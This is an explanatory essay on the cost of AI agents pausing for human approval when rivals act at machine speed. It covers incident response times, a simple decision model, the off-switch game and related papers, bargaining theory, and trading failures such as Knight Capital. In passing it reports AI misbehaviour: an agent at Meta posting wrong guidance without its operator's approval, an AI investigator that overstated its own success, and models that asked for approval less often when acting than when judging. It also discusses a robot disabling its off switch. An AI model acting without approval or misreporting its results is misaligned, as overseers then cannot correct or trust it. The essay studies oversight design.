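# The cost of pausing to consult a human when rival AI agents act at once

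## What does it mean for an agent to pause and ask a human?

An AI agent is a program that takes actions towards a goal by itself, such as running commands, moving money, answering offers or changing settings. Many organisations require a person to approve certain actions before an agent takes them. Deferral is the agent's pause to get that person's decision. The effect of the pause depends mostly on who else is acting in the meantime. If nobody is, the work gets done a little later. If an intruder, a competing trader or a rival bidder is acting at machine speed, the situation may have changed by the time the person answers.

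### The clock of one request

Suppose that at 3:40 in the morning a company's security agent detects a stranger using an employee's stolen login on a server. One command would isolate the server, cutting it off from the rest of the network. But the server also takes customers' payments, so company policy lets only the engineer on call use that command. The agent sends the engineer a request and waits for an answer.

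Detection is quick. In tests of *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a research system for teams that monitor company networks, alerts went out an average of 2.31 seconds after the first suspicious event. Nearly all of that time was spent waiting for enough events, since an alert required 25 and the testers supplied ten a second. Writing and sending the request should add no more than a few seconds.

The alert then has to reach a person, who may be asleep. The largest sample of response times comes from incident.io, a company that sells software for handling outages. Its undated benchmark, *What does good incident management look like?*, covers more than 100,000 incidents. The median time from an alert to the first message typed by a human was 4.1 minutes at small companies and 4.7 at large ones, and nearly twice as long overnight. The first person on the rota missed about one page in six, which then went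 to someone else. These were ordinary outages, not break-ins, but the paging process and rotas are much the same. Google's *Being On-Call* gives five minutes as a typical response target for time-critical services and thirty for less urgent ones. Organisation affects response times a good deal. *Evaluating the Impact of Emergency Department Length of Stay* describes a military training hospital where paged consultants took 55 minutes on average to call back, and 20 minutes after the hospital introduced a standard paging procedure.

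Reading an alert takes longer than noticing it, because the engineer has to work out whether the login is really stolen and what the stranger has touched. *SherAgent* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a study done with the security team of a large internet company, estimates that investigating one serious alert takes 10 to 20 minutes. That figure is uncertain, because it comes from a questionnaire answered by ten practitioners and the paper gives the same range for the time that its own tool saves. *Agentic Observability* (Bharadwaj and Tu, 2026) reports firmer numbers from Adobe's online shop, though they are for technical faults rather than security alerts. On-call engineers there needed 18.4 minutes on average to get from an alert to a usable diagnosis, and support staff needed 33.2.

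The physical act of approving takes almost no time. In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) had 1,469 adults press a button when a bull's-eye appeared on a screen, which took them 231 milliseconds on average. But this engineer was asleep ten minutes ago, and their judgement may still be impaired. Sleep inertia, the impairment that follows waking, typically takes 15 to 30 minutes to clear, according to *Exercising Caution Upon Waking*. Kovac, Vincent and colleagues (2023), in *A preliminary framework for managing sleep inertia in occupational settings*, report that it can last up to two hours and is worse for people who wake between about three and five in the morning. It is less clear how much sleep inertia harms a decision of this kind. *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* cites an experiment in which junior officers woken early for a simulated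 crisis made markedly worse decisions than a daytime group, but its own test found that waking people at night did not make them rely more on an initial number.

Once the engineer approves, the command takes effect within seconds. The midpoints of these ranges add up to about twenty minutes, so the approval comes at about four o'clock. The machines account for perhaps ten seconds of that time. AI tools can shorten the reading. Adobe's agent produced its diagnosis in 2.3 minutes, and SherAgent needs less than four. An engineer who accepted such a summary without checking it could answer in ten or twelve minutes, most of them spent on being reached and waking up. Waiting until the engineer is fully alert would cancel the time saved. For non-urgent calls, Kovac and colleagues propose, among other measures, a 30-minute gap between waking and working.

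### Approval delay and decision window

Whether the human's answer comes in time depends on the approval delay and the decision window. The approval delay is the time from the agent's request until the human's answer takes effect, which is about twenty minutes here. The decision window is the time during which the action can still achieve its purpose. Isolating the server is useful only until the intruder has moved to another computer or taken what they came for.

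Windows differ far more between fields than human response times do. The table below gives measured human response times and order-of-magnitude estimates of the windows.

| Timescale | What a person can do | What closes in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Millionths to thousandths of a second | Nothing | A price gap in automated share trading |
| Tenths of a second | Press a button at an expected signal: 0.23 seconds, as Woods and colleagues measured | An auction for one advertising slot on a web page |
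| Minutes | Notice an alert and respond: 4 to 5 minutes by day and nearly double at night, in incident.io's data | The opening moves of a fast network intrusion |
| Tens of minutes | Read and diagnose an alert: 10 to 20 minutes for Li and colleagues, 18 for Bharadwaj and Tu | The spread of a more typical intrusion |
| Hours to days | Consult colleagues, sleep on it | A price negotiation between two companies |

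Even with good staffing, people can't approve individual share trades or advertising bids in time, so any human permission has to come in advance and cover many actions at once. In a negotiation over a supply contract, a twenty-minute pause will usually go unnoticed. In an intrusion, though, getting approval takes about as long as the window for deciding, so a few minutes' difference in either can change the outcome.

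### Where the human stands

People describe these arrangements by the human's position relative to a "loop" of machine decisions. A human in the loop must approve an action before it happens, while a human on the loop watches the machine act by itself and can stop it. Human Rights Watch applied the terms to weapons in 2012, and DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, finds much the same general meanings in American defence policy. In civilian examples from the Spanish government's data portal datos.gob.es (2026), a doctor who confirms every tumour that an AI system flags is in the loop, and a bank analyst who can reverse an AI system's block on a suspicious payment is on it. Review after the fact is looser still, since the person learns of the action only once it is complete.

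Under the first arrangement, the server stays connected until about four o'clock. Under the second, the agent isolates it at 3:40 and the engineer can reconnect it. Under review after the fact, the engineer reads about the isolation in the morning. The human is equally slow in all three, but when the agent acts first, the delay prolongs a mistaken isolation instead of the intrusion. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Union's data protection supervisor, nonetheless treats real-time oversight as potentially the most consequential kind, because a person can still step in before the output takes effect. *Human Agency and Oversight*, which repeats the definitions of an EU expert group, says that intervention in every decision cycle is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable".

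An agent labelled as needing human approval may not get meaningful review in practice. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), a proposed standard for describing agents at banks and insurers, has one tier for agents that have a person approve every material action. To qualify, an institution must show from its logs that reviewers take time over approvals and sometimes edit or reject what the agent proposes. If reviewers accept everything by reflex, the agent moves to the tier for systems that run on their own and ask for help when unsure, regardless of the software settings.

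### Three costs of waiting

Arguments about deferral often run together three different costs.

When no rival is involved, an agent that pauses to ask a human usually gets the same result later. This plain delay is a small drawback for many agents. Of the 20 deployed systems covered by the interviews in *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 15 could run in the background, some in hourly or overnight batches, and only five needed to respond in real time.

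A lost opportunity is worse, because a rival's move closes the decision window before the approval arrives. If the intruder reaches a second computer at 3:52 and the engineer approves at 4:00, the agent isolates a server that the intruder no longer needs. The intruder may not know that anyone was waiting for permission, and would have worked at the same pace anyway.

In time exploitation, a rival deliberately takes advantage of the approval delay by acting during it, lengthening it, or choosing to act when it will be longest. An intruder might strike at 3:40 because the engineer will be asleep, or set off fifty false alarms so that the real one takes longer to find.

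Time exploitation differs from a lost opportunity in that the rival would have behaved differently if the agent had needed no approval. Evidence that slow defenders lose to fast attackers therefore doesn't by itself show that anyone exploited the approval step. The distinction also affects the remedy. A better rota that cuts the typical delay from twenty minutes to ten will defeat some of the intruders who are merely fast, but it will do much less against one who waits for a night when the first engineer misses the page. The longest delay matters more than the median against such a rival, and the published benchmarks mostly report medians.

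### The case against routine approval

In May 2026 The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, published an opinion piece arguing that against an opponent acting at machine speed "a human review step can be both a safeguard and a structural disadvantage". It argues that AI can cut the time needed to observe and interpret a situation to almost nothing, but the whole cycle still moves at human speed if a person makes the decision. An adversary who removes the person doesn't have this limit. The piece applies this argument only to decisions where speed settles the outcome, and describes it as easier to accept in cyber defence than in lethal force. It recommends that people continue to make decisions about planning, logistics and personnel.

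The piece also argues that a reviewer who repeats the AI's work loses much of the time the AI saved, while one who doesn't is poorly placed to find its mistakes. It accepts that a quick sanity check catches some obvious errors, but expects reviewers under pressure to end up approving work without really checking it. Its example doesn't involve AI. Microsoft employed "digital escorts" in the United States to enter changes that engineers in China had prepared for government cloud systems, and many of the escorts did not understand what they were entering. Review of this kind adds delay without removing the danger. The piece recommends either making the review meaningful, by slowing the system or narrowing its scope, or admitting that the machine is deciding and designing the controls accordingly.

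An organisation can test the claim about hasty review on its own staff. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* suggests adding harmless but wrong proposals to the queue, intercepting them before they take effect, and counting how many the reviewers catch. The evidence for the claim of structural disadvantage is weaker. The piece's main figures show how quickly attackers now exploit newly published software flaws, but not how often a defender lost because a request was waiting for an answer.

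### Why have agents ask at all?

Agents make mistakes, and some are hard to spot from the agent's own account. When Li and colleagues audited an AI investigator already in use at their partner company, they found that it had reached the right result in 64.7% of cases. Its self-reported success rate was much higher, mainly because it wrote plausible reports that were wrong. Alerts are unreliable too. incident.io's customers see a median of 11 alerts for each accepted incident at small companies and 25 to 34 at larger ones. Some of those will be repeats, but an agent that isolated a server at every alert would still cause many outages. Agents can also cause harm by misleading people. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Scaling Intelligence* describes how in March 2026 an agent at Meta posted wrong guidance on an internal forum without its operator's approval, and a second employee acted on it.

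A human check does not always improve accuracy. Adobe's agent identified the faulty component in 88.4% of alerts, while engineers identified it in 82.4% of an earlier set of similar alerts. Bhasker (2026) argues in *The Accelerated Swivel Chair* that human review only moves the errors, often to "one fatigued human at 2am". A check helps most when the person knows something the agent does not, for example that the owner of an apparently stolen login is travelling and working odd hours.

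Another reason to ask a human is accountability. Somebody has to answer for taking payments offline, and a request for approval gives the decision to a person with the authority to make it. Singapore's IMDA, the regulator for media and digital technology, recommends in its 2026 framework for agents that organisations define checkpoints for human approval, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions. Approval provides accountability only if the person has real control. The European Union paper uses Madeleine Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest human operator lacks that control but takes the blame, which protects the system's reputation.

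The last reason is uncertainty about what the agent is pursuing. Access systems check whether an identity has permission to act, but the Council on Foreign Relations points out that they weren't built to verify that an agent's actions match the intent of the person who dispatched it. An agent told to stop intrusions may treat a disabled payment server as a success. Even one that gives some weight to keeping payments running has to guess how much. The engineer may know whether the company would rather lose an hour of sales or a customer database, and quite possibly nobody has written that down where the agent could read it.

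## When is it worth asking if a rival may move first?

Whether it is worth asking depends mainly on how likely the agent is to be wrong, how bad a mistake would be, and how likely the rival is to move before the human replies. The small model below combines these factors. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are made up.

### A model of one contested decision

Suppose an agent could take some action now, such as isolating the server at 3:40. With probability p the action is right and gains G. Otherwise it is wrong and loses L. Getting a human's answer takes T minutes, during which a rival may move first. If the rival is equally likely to move in any minute, at an average rate k, the probability that the opportunity is still open when the answer arrives is S = exp(−kT). For a rival that takes ten minutes on average, k is 0.1 per minute, and the opportunity is still open 61% of the time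 after five minutes, 37% after ten and 14% after twenty. If the rival moves first, the agent misses the gain and suffers an extra loss D, such as having to clean a second computer.

Assume for now that the reviewer approves every right action and stops every wrong one, and that an agent acting at once always beats the rival. The comparison takes four steps:

- Acting at once is worth pG − (1 − p)L on average.
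- Asking is worth SpG − (1 − S)D. If the opportunity survives, a right action goes ahead and a wrong one costs nothing. If it doesn't, the agent loses D.
- The advantage of asking over acting is therefore SpG − (1 − S)D − pG + (1 − p)L.
- Collecting the terms that contain (1 − S) turns this into (1 − p)L − (1 − S)(pG + D).

So asking is better when

(1 − p)L > (1 − S)(pG + D).

The left side is the average harm from mistakes that the reviewer would prevent. The right side is the chance that the rival acts first, multiplied by what the agent then loses. The formula slightly overstates the expected loss from waiting in the server case, because if the login was not stolen, there is no intruder and D never arises.

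### Working through the numbers

Take p = 0.95, G = 10, D = 0 and a rival who needs ten minutes on average. If a mistake loses 100, acting at once is worth 9.5 − 5 = 4.5. Asking avoids the expected loss of 5 but risks the expected gain of 9.5, so it is better as long as the rival's chance of moving first is below 5/9.5, or about 53%. The chance reaches that level after about 7.5 minutes. The on-call engineer takes twenty minutes, which makes asking worth only 1.3. Halving the delay to ten minutes raises that to 3.5, still less than the 4.5 from acting at once.

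If a mistake causes a loss of 500, the reviewer prevents an average harm of 25, while the rival can take away at most 9.5, so asking is better however fast the rival is. Acting unchecked is worth −15.5, so even doing nothing and letting the rival win would be better. In general, with a perfect reviewer, asking beats acting at every rival speed exactly when acting unchecked is worse than giving up the prize. With these values of p, G and D, that happens when L is above 190.

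| Cost of a mistake (L) | Extra loss if the rival wins (D) | Share of mistakes the reviewer catches | Asking beats acting if the answer comes within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | All | 7.5 minutes |
| 100 | 10 | All | 3 minutes |
| 100 | 0 | One fifth | 2 minutes |
| 500 | 0 | All | Any time |
| 500 | 20 | All | 19 minutes |

The result is very sensitive to p. With L = 100 and D = 0, asking is better at any speed once p falls below about 0.91, and few organisations can tell whether an agent is right 95% or 90% of the time. An agent that overstates its own success rate, like the AI investigator that Li and colleagues audited, would fail to ask in many cases where it should.

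Agents may also fail to follow a rule they appear to accept. *DelegationBench* (2026), a set of 156 scenarios for testing when agents stop to ask, compared what models did when acting with what they chose when judging a proposed action. Every model tested asked less often when acting. An organisation that sets its approval policy by questioning a model about hypothetical cases will probably overestimate how often the model will ask.

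### How the cost of waiting grows

Models of asking that don't include a rival often assign a fixed cost to each unit of delay. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) study several agents that share one person, who is available only some of the time. Each unfinished task adds a fixed cost per period, so the cost of waiting rises linearly. There are separate costs for notifying the person and for the time they spend answering.

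In a contest, the first minutes of delay reduce the expected gain the most. With the numbers above, the first five minutes reduce it by 3.7, and the five minutes between the twentieth and the twenty-fifth reduce it by 0.5, because by then the rival has usually won. Making a slow approval process modestly faster therefore achieves little against a fast rival. One finding of Wang and colleagues still applies. An agent with other work to do can be better off asking sooner, because the person can answer while it carries on. An agent that can foresee a contested decision could shorten T in the same way, by asking before the opportunity arises.

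In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) had already built a more general model, in which the harm from waiting can follow any pattern that never decreases before a deadline. They combined it with the probability that the human responds by a given moment. They became interested in the problem through software assistants that arranged meetings for their own research group. An early version waited indefinitely for its user's decision while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which the assistant decided for itself, and one assistant wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. The later version planned a sequence of steps, such as asking, postponing the meeting to buy time, and taking the decision back if no answer came. However, the delays affected teammates, who had no reason to prolong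 them.

### A reviewer who misses mistakes

Real reviewers miss things. Let c be the share of wrong actions that the reviewer catches. Asking is now worth S[pG − (1 − p)(1 − c)L] − (1 − S)D, and it beats acting when

cS(1 − p)L > (1 − S)[pG + D − (1 − p)L].

With L = 100 and a reviewer who catches only a fifth of mistakes, the limit falls from 7.5 minutes to about 2. If the reviewer approves everything (c = 0), any delay is a loss when the action was worth taking. Refusing good actions lowers the limit less in this example. With a reviewer who catches every mistake but also turns down a tenth of the right actions, the limit is still 6.4 minutes.

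When L = 500 and the reviewer is weak, asking still beats acting, but both lose on average, so the agent should do neither. Asking loses less only because the reviewer stops a few disasters and the rival sometimes moves first, which removes the agent's chance to cause one.

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, prove that review raises overall accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the model on the cases the model hands over. They tested this on a system that predicts days when the Columbia River is warm enough to harm salmon. They predicted that review would break even at a reviewer accuracy of about 93%, and measured the break-even point at between 90% and 95%. An agent's overall accuracy is the wrong figure to compare with the reviewer's, because the cases it hands over should be the hard ones.

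Whether to ask also depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. In the same study, a missed warm day cost as much as 100 reviews, and a false alarm as much as three. With a perfect reviewer, the best rule was to check a "safe" prediction if it had more than a 1% chance of being wrong, and a "too warm" prediction if it had more than a 33% chance. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, concludes that an agent should defer where its own expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the cost of asking, not simply where it is least certain. If the expert would be guessing too, a very uncertain case may not be worth the delay.

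### When the rival adapts

So far the rival's speed and the approval delay have been fixed. A rival who learns that the agent defers can change both.

The rival acts first with probability 1 − exp(−kT), where T is the approval delay and k is one divided by the rival's average time to act. If the agent acts at once, this probability is zero at any speed, so in the model the rival has no reason to spend money on being faster. If approval takes ten minutes, a rival that cuts its average time from ten minutes to five raises its chance of winning from 63% to 86%. If approval takes an hour, the slower rival already wins almost every time and gains almost nothing by speeding up. The incentive to speed up is strongest when the approval delay is about as long as the rival's average time. Doubling the rival's speed also halves the longest delay at which asking is still worthwhile.

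The rival can also choose when to act. Suppose answers take five minutes for eighteen hours of the day and twenty minutes for the other six, with L = 100 and a perfect reviewer as before. Against a rival that arrives at random times, always asking is worth 4.6 on average, slightly more than the 4.5 from always acting. If the rival learns the schedule and arrives only during the six slow hours, asking is worth 1.3, even though the average delay over the day is the same. A rival might also lengthen the delay, for instance by filling the reviewer's queue with other requests.

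A rival can also exploit an agent that never asks. If the rival knows that the agent isolates any server where a stolen login appears, it can use one on the payment server to get that server taken offline. In the model, this lowers p. With L = 100, a drop in p from 0.95 to 0.90 reduces the value of acting at once from 4.5 to −1. Removing the approval step might therefore replace one weakness with another. Which is worse depends on whether it is easier for the rival to act before a human approves the agent's response or to fool the agent.

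Time exploitation needs three conditions. First, the pause must be predictable or visible, because a rival can't plan around it without knowing when the agent is waiting. A published approval policy would reveal enough, as would a few probes that show how long the agent takes to react. Second, the rival must want something that it can take from the agent or secure first. An agent waiting for permission to rename some files has nothing a rival wants. Third, there must be no practical way to undo the loss. If the engineer could reverse at four o'clock everything the intruder had done since 3:40, the intruder would gain little from those twenty minutes. Data theft can't be undone, because nobody can make the thief forget the data. A holding action removes this third condition by keeping the damage reversible until the human answers.

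### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the best-known argument that an AI system should defer to humans. A robot wants to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. It can act without consulting the human, for example by disabling its off switch, which gives the human some value U that may be positive or negative. It can switch itself off, which is worth zero. Or it can announce its plan and wait for the human to either allow the action or switch the robot off.

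A rational human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. A robot that waits therefore gets the good outcomes and avoids the bad ones, so waiting is never worse than either alternative. It is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with a standard result in decision theory, that free information never has negative expected value to a rational decision-maker. Here, the robot learns from the human's choice whether its plan was good.

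With the numbers from the earlier example, U in this game is +10 with probability 0.95 and −100 with probability 0.05, so acting is worth 4.5 and waiting is worth 9.5. The advantage of waiting is 5, which is the average harm, (1 − p)L, that the reviewer prevents. The two models agree because the off-switch game has no delay, which is the same as setting S = 1. In its payoff table, an action that the human approves is worth the same U as an action taken at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention adding a penalty for disabling the off switch, but that would make deferring even more attractive. In a contest, the agent should accept an expected loss from delay of at most 5 to get the answer.

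The paper also weakens the argument by allowing the human to make mistakes. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer an off switch, because the car has a good idea of what it should do and the toddler would use the switch badly. In general, a robot has more reason to defer when it is more uncertain, and less when the human's choices are more erratic. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds a further exception even with a rational human. In its example, always waiting is not the best policy when only the human knows which version of an operating system is running and only the agent knows which version its file-deleting code works on.

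### What changes when asking has a price

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, add a penalty for communication. A robot that is certain of the human's preferences then never defers, even to a perfectly rational human, because it would incur the penalty without learning anything. An uncertain robot defers only if it expects what it learns to outweigh the penalty. They conclude that people who value the off switch shouldn't penalise the robot for sending messages. That advice works when the human sets the penalty, but in a contest much of the penalty depends on the rival, and the human can't remove that part.

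In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) turn the single choice into a repeated one. At each step the agent either acts or asks, and the human either trusts it or oversees it, with penalties for the interaction. Under certain assumptions about how the agent's and human's rewards are related, including that asking is a burden for the agent, they prove that whenever the agent gains by acting more independently, the human is no worse off. The proof covers two players. A rival with fixed habits could be treated as part of the environment, but one that changes its timing in response to the agent's policy would be a third player with its own interests, which the proof doesn't cover.

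Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, builds on both lines of work and gives each side private knowledge. In the main example, a warehouse robot wants to make a fast grab from a high shelf. Its sensors show a failing bracket that the human operator can't see, and only the operator knows how much they care about safety compared with speed. The grab is worth −840 on average to an operator who cares about safety, whereas with a sound shelf it would be worth +430. Asking lowers the payoff by 100. If the operator treats the question as a warning, the robot should ask whenever it puts the chance that the operator cares about safety above 100/840, or about 12%. In the example that chance is 50%, so asking is clearly worthwhile.

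Asking doesn't help if the operator doesn't take the question as a warning. Before hearing from the robot, the operator thinks there is a 30% chance that the grab is unsafe, which makes its average value +49, so they would let it go ahead. The robot expects this and doesn't ask, which avoids losing the 100, and the stack will probably topple. Tong calls the range of cases like this a "slab" of avoidable harm. In the terms used above, the operator has c = 0, so a review would lose the 100 and catch nothing. The remedy is to make requests informative, either through an agreed rule that the robot asks only when it has found a problem or by keeping requests rare.

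Tong's fee for asking is the same whatever the delay and whoever else is acting. In a contest, the loss from asking is (1 − S)(pG + D), which depends on the size of the prize and the rival's speed. It also changes if the rival learns about the policy. A threshold tuned to last month's rivals could therefore be wrong this month, while the robot's 12% does not change. The lesson about warnings matters more in a contest because, when the human ignores a request, the agent loses time against its rival as well as the fee.

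### Schelling's negotiator with tied hands

The economist Thomas Schelling argues in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that having to consult someone can be an advantage, an instance of his principle that "in bargaining, weakness is often strength". In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer. If the seller knows this, the buyer may struggle to hold out for a lower price. Schelling then makes the buyer an agent for a company whose directors have authorised at most $16,000 and can't meet again for several months. If the seller knows all this, the choice is between $16,000 and no sale, and the seller accepts.

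A buyer's agent gains bargaining power from a spending limit when the seller can see that nobody can be reached in time to raise it. If the agent could phone a director and get $18,000 approved in twenty minutes, the seller would ask for $18,000 and wait. An AI agent that pauses for a human who usually answers, and usually says yes, loses time without gaining bargaining power. Faster approval could therefore weaken an agent in a negotiation if the other side learns that the agent can quickly get a higher offer approved.

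According to Schelling, the tactic works only if the other side sees and understands the restriction. Otherwise it is a needless loss of flexibility. He adds that it fails if the other side commits first, for example if the seller has already made a binding promise not to go below $19,000. When both sides bind themselves like this, there is no sale, even though both would have gained from one. Giving an agent strict instructions can also create problems between the agent and its employer. *Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining* notes that research following Schelling has focused on how such contracts affect the other side, and less on how the goal of influencing that side interacts with giving the agent proper incentives.

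Limited authority can also protect against threats. Schelling's examples include the time lock on a bank vault and trucks with signs saying that the driver doesn't control the alarm and locks. There is little point in threatening someone who can't comply. An AI agent that needs a person's approval to release a large payment has some of the same protection against a fraudster who insists that the money must go out within five minutes. The protection depends on the person being harder to pressure than the agent, and it works best if the fraudster knows about the rule beforehand.

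Which argument applies depends mostly on whether the other party needs the agent's agreement. The seller can't get the company's money unless the buyer signs, so the seller has to accept the buyer's limits. An intruder doesn't need anyone to sign and can steal while the agent waits for a human. In that case the model applies, and asking is worthwhile if the mistakes a human would catch would cause a bigger loss than what the rival might take in the meantime.

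Some situations contain both: the seller may have to deal with this buyer's limit, but a second buyer can come along and offer more. Suppose the first buyer could settle at $18,000, for a gain of $2,000, but holds out for $16,000 and a gain of $4,000. Holding out is better only if the chance of losing the house to the second buyer is below one half. If second buyers turn up after ten days on average, the first buyer can hold out for about a week. An agent in a market with many competing buyers may have much less time than that, and its fixed limit then mainly helps its competitors.

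## What happened to human approval in electronic trading?

Until the early 2000s, people on trading floors and at desks handled most financial trades, as Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) recall in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*. Computers now handle nearly all of them, and nobody approves individual orders. Trading firms kept some human control but moved it to other points in the process. Their experience shows what a slow participant loses to faster machines, and what can go wrong when machines act quickly and nobody can stop them.

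### Order books and stale quotes

A stock exchange keeps an order book for each share, which lists the price and quantity of every open offer to buy or sell. Suppose the best open offers for a share are to buy at £9.99 and to sell at £10.00. Anyone who sends an order to buy at £10.00 or more trades at once with whoever offered to sell at £10.00. If several traders offered that price, the one whose offer has been open longest trades first. Traders can add or cancel offers at any moment, and the exchange processes their messages one at a time in order of arrival.

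Many of the open offers come from market makers, firms that quote both a buying and a selling price and hope to earn the difference, called the spread, which here is one penny. A quote becomes stale when the share's value changes before the market maker updates the price. If news makes the share worth £10.03, whoever accepts the old offer at £10.00 gains three pence a share at the market maker's expense. Profiting from stale quotes in this way is called latency arbitrage. The winner needs no secret information, because the other firms have seen the same news.

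### One race, step by step

1. The price of an American share-index future jumps in Chicago. The signal reaches London, where several firms' computers calculate that the share is now worth more than £10.00.
2. The market maker's computer sends a message cancelling its offer. Other firms' computers send orders to buy at £10.00, usually with an instruction to fill the order immediately or cancel it.
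3. The messages reach the exchange within millionths of a second of each other. The exchange checks them, puts them in a single queue and processes the first.
4. If the first message is a buy order large enough to take the whole offer, that firm gets the shares at the old price. The market maker receives a reply that it is too late to cancel, and the other buyers learn that their orders have expired. If the cancellation comes first, all the buyers fail.

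In the London races that Aquilina and colleagues studied, the first successful message most commonly beat the first failed one by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. The average gap was 79 millionths. Nearly 3,000 races of average length could run one after another in the 0.23 seconds a person needs to press a button. The number of messages would also overwhelm any reviewer. For the roughly 350 shares in the study, traders and the exchange sent each other about 1,700 messages per second of trading.

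A firm that needed a person's approval for each cancellation would therefore lose every race over its quotes. It would also gain little from the approval, because wrongly cancelling one offer does hardly any harm, and the dangerous mistakes in trading are those a machine repeats thousands of times.

### What the London messages show

Before this study, researchers could not see the races directly. Ordinary order-book data record only changes to the book, so they omit failed attempts to trade or cancel. The data would show that one firm bought at £10.00, but not that four others had tried. The exchange's message log contains the failed attempts and the replies to them. Britain's financial regulator used its legal powers to obtain this log from the London Stock Exchange for 43 trading days between August and October 2015.

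Aquilina and colleagues counted an event as a race when at least two participants acted on the same share at the same price, at least one of them was trying to trade, and some succeeded while others failed. All this had to happen too quickly for the second participant to have been reacting to the first, within a window that averaged about 200 millionths of a second.

The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. If messages had arrived at random, fewer than four pairs a day would have been close enough together to look like a race. The races took up 0.043 seconds of the day for each share but accounted for about 22% of trading volume. Firms trying to trade won about 90% of the races, and firms trying to cancel an order won the rest.

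Six firms accounted for more than 80% of both wins and losses. The average race was worth about half a tick (a tick is the smallest possible price change), or roughly £2. In about one race in five, the winner had lost money a second later because the price didn't move as far as the signal had suggested.

These small sums add up to about £60 million a year in Britain. Applying the London results to trading volumes elsewhere gives about $5 billion a year for the world's stock markets. That figure is much less certain than the London ones because the calculation doesn't adjust for differences in how other markets work. It also excludes futures, bonds and currencies. The London results themselves depend on how long a window counts as "the same time" and how many participants make a race. Across the alternatives tested in the study, races made up between 10% and 44% of volume, and the worldwide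 total ranged from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion.

### What slowness costs

Most of the losers were machines belonging to the fastest firms, and the three firms that won the most races also lost the most. A firm that loses by ten millionths of a second wouldn't have won by removing a human reviewer. In about 4% of races, the losing message reached the exchange first and lost only by luck, because the exchange's computers processed the other one sooner.

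Slower firms lost money to faster ones. Participants outside the top six owned 58% of the quotes taken in races, by value, but took only 20%. They tried to cancel during a race less than 8% of the time, compared with 35% for the top six. Aquilina and colleagues' best guess is that by the time an owner's computer detects that a quote is stale, it has usually already received notice that the quote is gone.

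However, speed gave firms that posted quotes only limited protection. When someone took their quotes in a race, the top six firms lost an average of 0.017% of the value traded and the others lost 0.019%. Outside races, both groups made a small profit from quoting. Aquilina and colleagues show in a model that a slow market maker can lose every race and still break even, because the spread it earns from ordinary customers covers the losses.

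Those customers pay for the races through slightly wider spreads. The cost is about £53 for every £1 million traded outside races, so a household buying £10,000 of shares pays about 50 pence. Ending latency arbitrage would reduce investors' trading costs by an estimated 17%, which matters to a large pension fund but hardly to someone who trades twice a year. Slow investors can still trade whenever they like, at a slightly worse price.

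When the slower firms in this study did try to cancel a quote that someone else was taking, nearly all their attempts arrived within a second. The study therefore doesn't show what would happen to a market maker that took twenty minutes to change a price. Such a firm would presumably have to quote a much wider spread or stop quoting. Fast firms deliberately profit from other firms' delay, which resembles time exploitation, but that delay comes from cables and computers, so the $5 billion doesn't measure the cost of human approval.

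### From approving orders to setting limits

People in trading firms now make most of their decisions before the software sends any orders. They choose the strategy, test the software and set limits on prices, quantities and total exposure. The software can then send any number of orders within those limits, and a separate check should block any order that would break them. This pre-authorisation works at machine speed because nobody has to approve each order. US rules have required brokers with direct access to exchanges to have such controls since 2011.

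During the day, staff are on the loop, watching positions and losses on a screen. They may notice a problem that the limits missed, but doing so takes minutes. They can then use a kill switch to stop a system from sending orders without first having to understand the problem. Firms can also set a kill switch to operate automatically when losses reach a certain level.

All of these controls have to be in place before they are needed. Knight Capital, one of the largest American brokers, had several of them in August 2012, but they didn't work together.

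### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the American markets regulator, describes the failure in detail. Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. To prepare for a new New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August, it had to update the software that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market.

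The new code reused a setting that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on its servers. In 2005 its programmers moved the code that signaled to Power Peg when a customer's order was complete, and nobody tested whether the function still worked. In late July 2012 a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the work.

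At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending staff emails that mentioned the order software and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30, and nobody acted on them.

When trading began, the eighth server started handling customers' orders with Power Peg. The old function no longer detected when an order was complete, so it kept sending more orders. From 212 customer orders, Knight's system made 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it hadn't meant to sell. Getting out of these positions cost it more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute the system had been running.

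The existing controls failed for different reasons:

| Control | What Knight had | Why it didn't stop the orders |
|---|---|---|
| Error messages | 97 emails before the market opened | Nobody had designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them |
| Price limit | A cap of 9.5% above or below the best market price | It didn't cover orders received before the opening, such as these |
| Position limit | $2 million for the account where the unwanted shares collected | Knight had not connected it to the software that sent orders |
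| Monitoring | A screen showing the firm's positions | It showed no limits, raised no alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy |
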